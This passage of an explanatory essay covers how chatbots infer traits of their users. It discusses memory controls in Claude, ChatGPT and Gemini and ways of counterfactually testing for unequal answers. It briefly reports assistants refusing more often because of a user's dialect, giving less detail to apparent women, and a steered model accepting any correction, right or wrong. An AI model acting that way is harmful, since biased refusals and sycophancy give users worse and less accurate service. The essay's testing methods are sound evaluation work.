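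Participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. But five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and one said a poor person might dislike having to select "low" social status. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its user model. That trust could be misplaced, since a chatbot can infer a user's age correctly and still give wrong information about paracetamol.

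The controls can have side effects too. Dana might set her education to "college" to get a more technical answer, but steering Llama that way also made it accept almost any correction, right or wrong. None of the dashboard's four entries covers knowledge of medicines, and education is only a rough proxy for it, so she could correct all four and still get a beginner's answer.

### What can users correct in current assistants?

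The leading assistants let users manage what they store, to varying degrees. Since August 2026, Claude has kept its memory as a list of short files, one per topic. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read, edit or delete every file. By default, Claude doesn't store information on sensitive topics such as health, race, religion or politics. Users can allow it to, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

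The default for sensitive topics protects privacy but loses some useful facts. If Dana mentions a liver condition in one chat and asks about paracetamol in another, remembering the first chat could protect her. The default less clearly covers a guess about her competence, because Claude also remembers users' communication preferences, and a note that she likes simple explanations would probably count as one.

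ChatGPT's memory is harder to inspect. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version in which a background process builds memories from many past chats, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The older version relied mainly on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. The new process also keeps memories up to date, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore into a past one. Tom's Guide, in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, points out that the new memory is harder to audit because it includes things ChatGPT has inferred and later revised.

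Users can read a summary of ChatGPT's memory and type corrections into it, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit some details. A list of sources that influenced an answer, such as past chats, can appear under it, but this list may also be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source. To remove a saved fact completely, users have to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any other copy in their files or connected apps.

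Correcting Gemini by deletion is similarly laborious. If users want to remove information that Gemini took from a connected app, Google tells them to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. Removing a false guess based on photos would therefore mean disconnecting the whole photo library. Android Authority found signs that Google is developing a "Personal snapshot" feature, which prompts Gemini to describe its information about the user and invites corrections. This would be easier, but such a description may leave out the model's assumptions, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found when they asked models about users' race.

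Users need more information to correct a false guess than a false fact. If an assistant has stored the wrong city for a user, she can replace it. If it has guessed from one translation request that she is learning French, she also needs to see the request to judge whether it supports the guess. Monteiro and colleagues showed users this evidence, and participants used it to work out why a guess was wrong. They suggest that users should be able to correct or withdraw false guesses, restrict the use of true ones, and let guesses about temporary matters expire. They acknowledge that reviewing every new guess would take effort, while setting one general preference would lose the context.

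Unlike TalkTuner, these memory controls don't show the guesses a model forms from the current chat. If Claude or ChatGPT infers from Dana's first message that she is a novice, memory may contain nothing for her to correct. She can only notice that the answer is too simple and say so.

### Settings that nobody opens

Memory controls help only people who use them. Memory is on by default for individual Claude users, and also for Gemini users in the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Suppose 30 in every 100 profiles contain a harmful mistake, one user in ten opens the memory page, and half of those who open it and have a mistake recognize it. On average, the controls would then correct 1.5 of the 30 mistakes.

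The people who check what an assistant has inferred about them may not be the ones who need to. TalkTuner's participants were mostly students and researchers in technical fields. Someone the assistant underestimates because she is unused to computers is less likely to search the settings, and someone who leaves after two messages won't open them. A layered answer protects both without their having to do anything.

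A control inside the conversation has a better chance of reaching them. The assistant could add one line, such as "I've kept this simple; say if you want the clinical detail", to tell Dana what it assumed and how to change it. But if every answer included such a line, she would soon stop reading it.

### Changing one thing about the user

Developers can run counterfactual tests to look for errors that users never report. A tester writes two versions of a request that differ only in an apparent trait of the user, such as a first name, a job, a dialect or a remark about schooling, and compares the answers. Any biography should be the same length in both versions, because extra text can change an answer by itself.

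Answers also vary by chance, so the tester should submit each version many times and check whether the answers differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version. Detecting a small difference takes a large sample. If an assistant refuses 3 percent of requests from one kind of user and 6 percent from another, the tester needs about 750 independent answers for each kind of user to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

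A difference is not always a fault, so testers should decide in advance which changes are acceptable:

| Measure | A difference that may help | A difference that probably harms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None | More errors when the user seems less educated |
| Refusal | Withholding a method after a threat | Refusing because of a dialect or football team |
| Content | Skipping definitions for an expert | Leaving out a warning or the dose |
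| Tone | Plainer words for a novice | Imitating broken English |
| Length | A short answer for someone in a hurry | Less detail when the user seems to be a woman |

The steering tests by Chen and colleagues showed that the answers changed, but not whether they got worse. The 30 questions for each trait included how to style one's hair for a formal event, and many people would want different answers to that question for men and women.

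Showing both versions, unlabeled, to both kinds of user would help test whether the adaptation works. If novices prefer the simple answer and nurses the technical one, it helps. If everybody prefers the same version, the group that normally gets the other one is getting worse service. TalkTuner may have had this problem, since some women got more detailed answers by setting their gender to male. The ratings could also replace the invented values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. But users won't notice that a warning is missing if they have never heard of it, so a specialist should separately check that each version contains the essential facts.

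Tests that state a user's trait outright are the easiest to build, but they can give false reassurance. A model trained to be careful with sentences such as "I am Black" may still react to a dialect or a neighborhood. In two models, stated race and dialect even had opposite effects on refusals. A good test includes cues of different strengths, from a plain statement to a name, an interest and the spelling of a single word.

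Subtle cues are harder to interpret, because changing someone's dialect also changes the wording of the request. If the answers get worse, the model may have made an assumption about the writer, or it may have interpreted the sentence less accurately. Testers can add a third version with unusual wording that suggests no particular group. If that version gets equally poor answers, the wording is probably the cause. The result is just as bad for the user, but the developer needs a different remedy. Steering avoids the problem because it doesn't change the wording, but outsiders can't use it on the leading commercial models.

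Most such tests compare single answers, so they miss errors that build up when simple answers lead users to ask simple follow-up questions. To catch these errors, a tester has to run each version for several turns with a simulated user who reacts to its answers, then compare what the two users have learned.

An assistant can also pass a counterfactual test by being equally unhelpful to everyone. One that always gave the novice's answer would show no difference between groups, but in the example at the start it would still score only 0.5 with every expert. Developers need to measure how good each answer is as well as how similar the answers are. The test only detects a gap, and the developer still has to choose between better guesses, more questions and layered answers to reduce it. Training on a Bayesian program's guesses, for example, helped small models learn more from each choice a user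 made, but it can't supply evidence missing from a two-message conversation.
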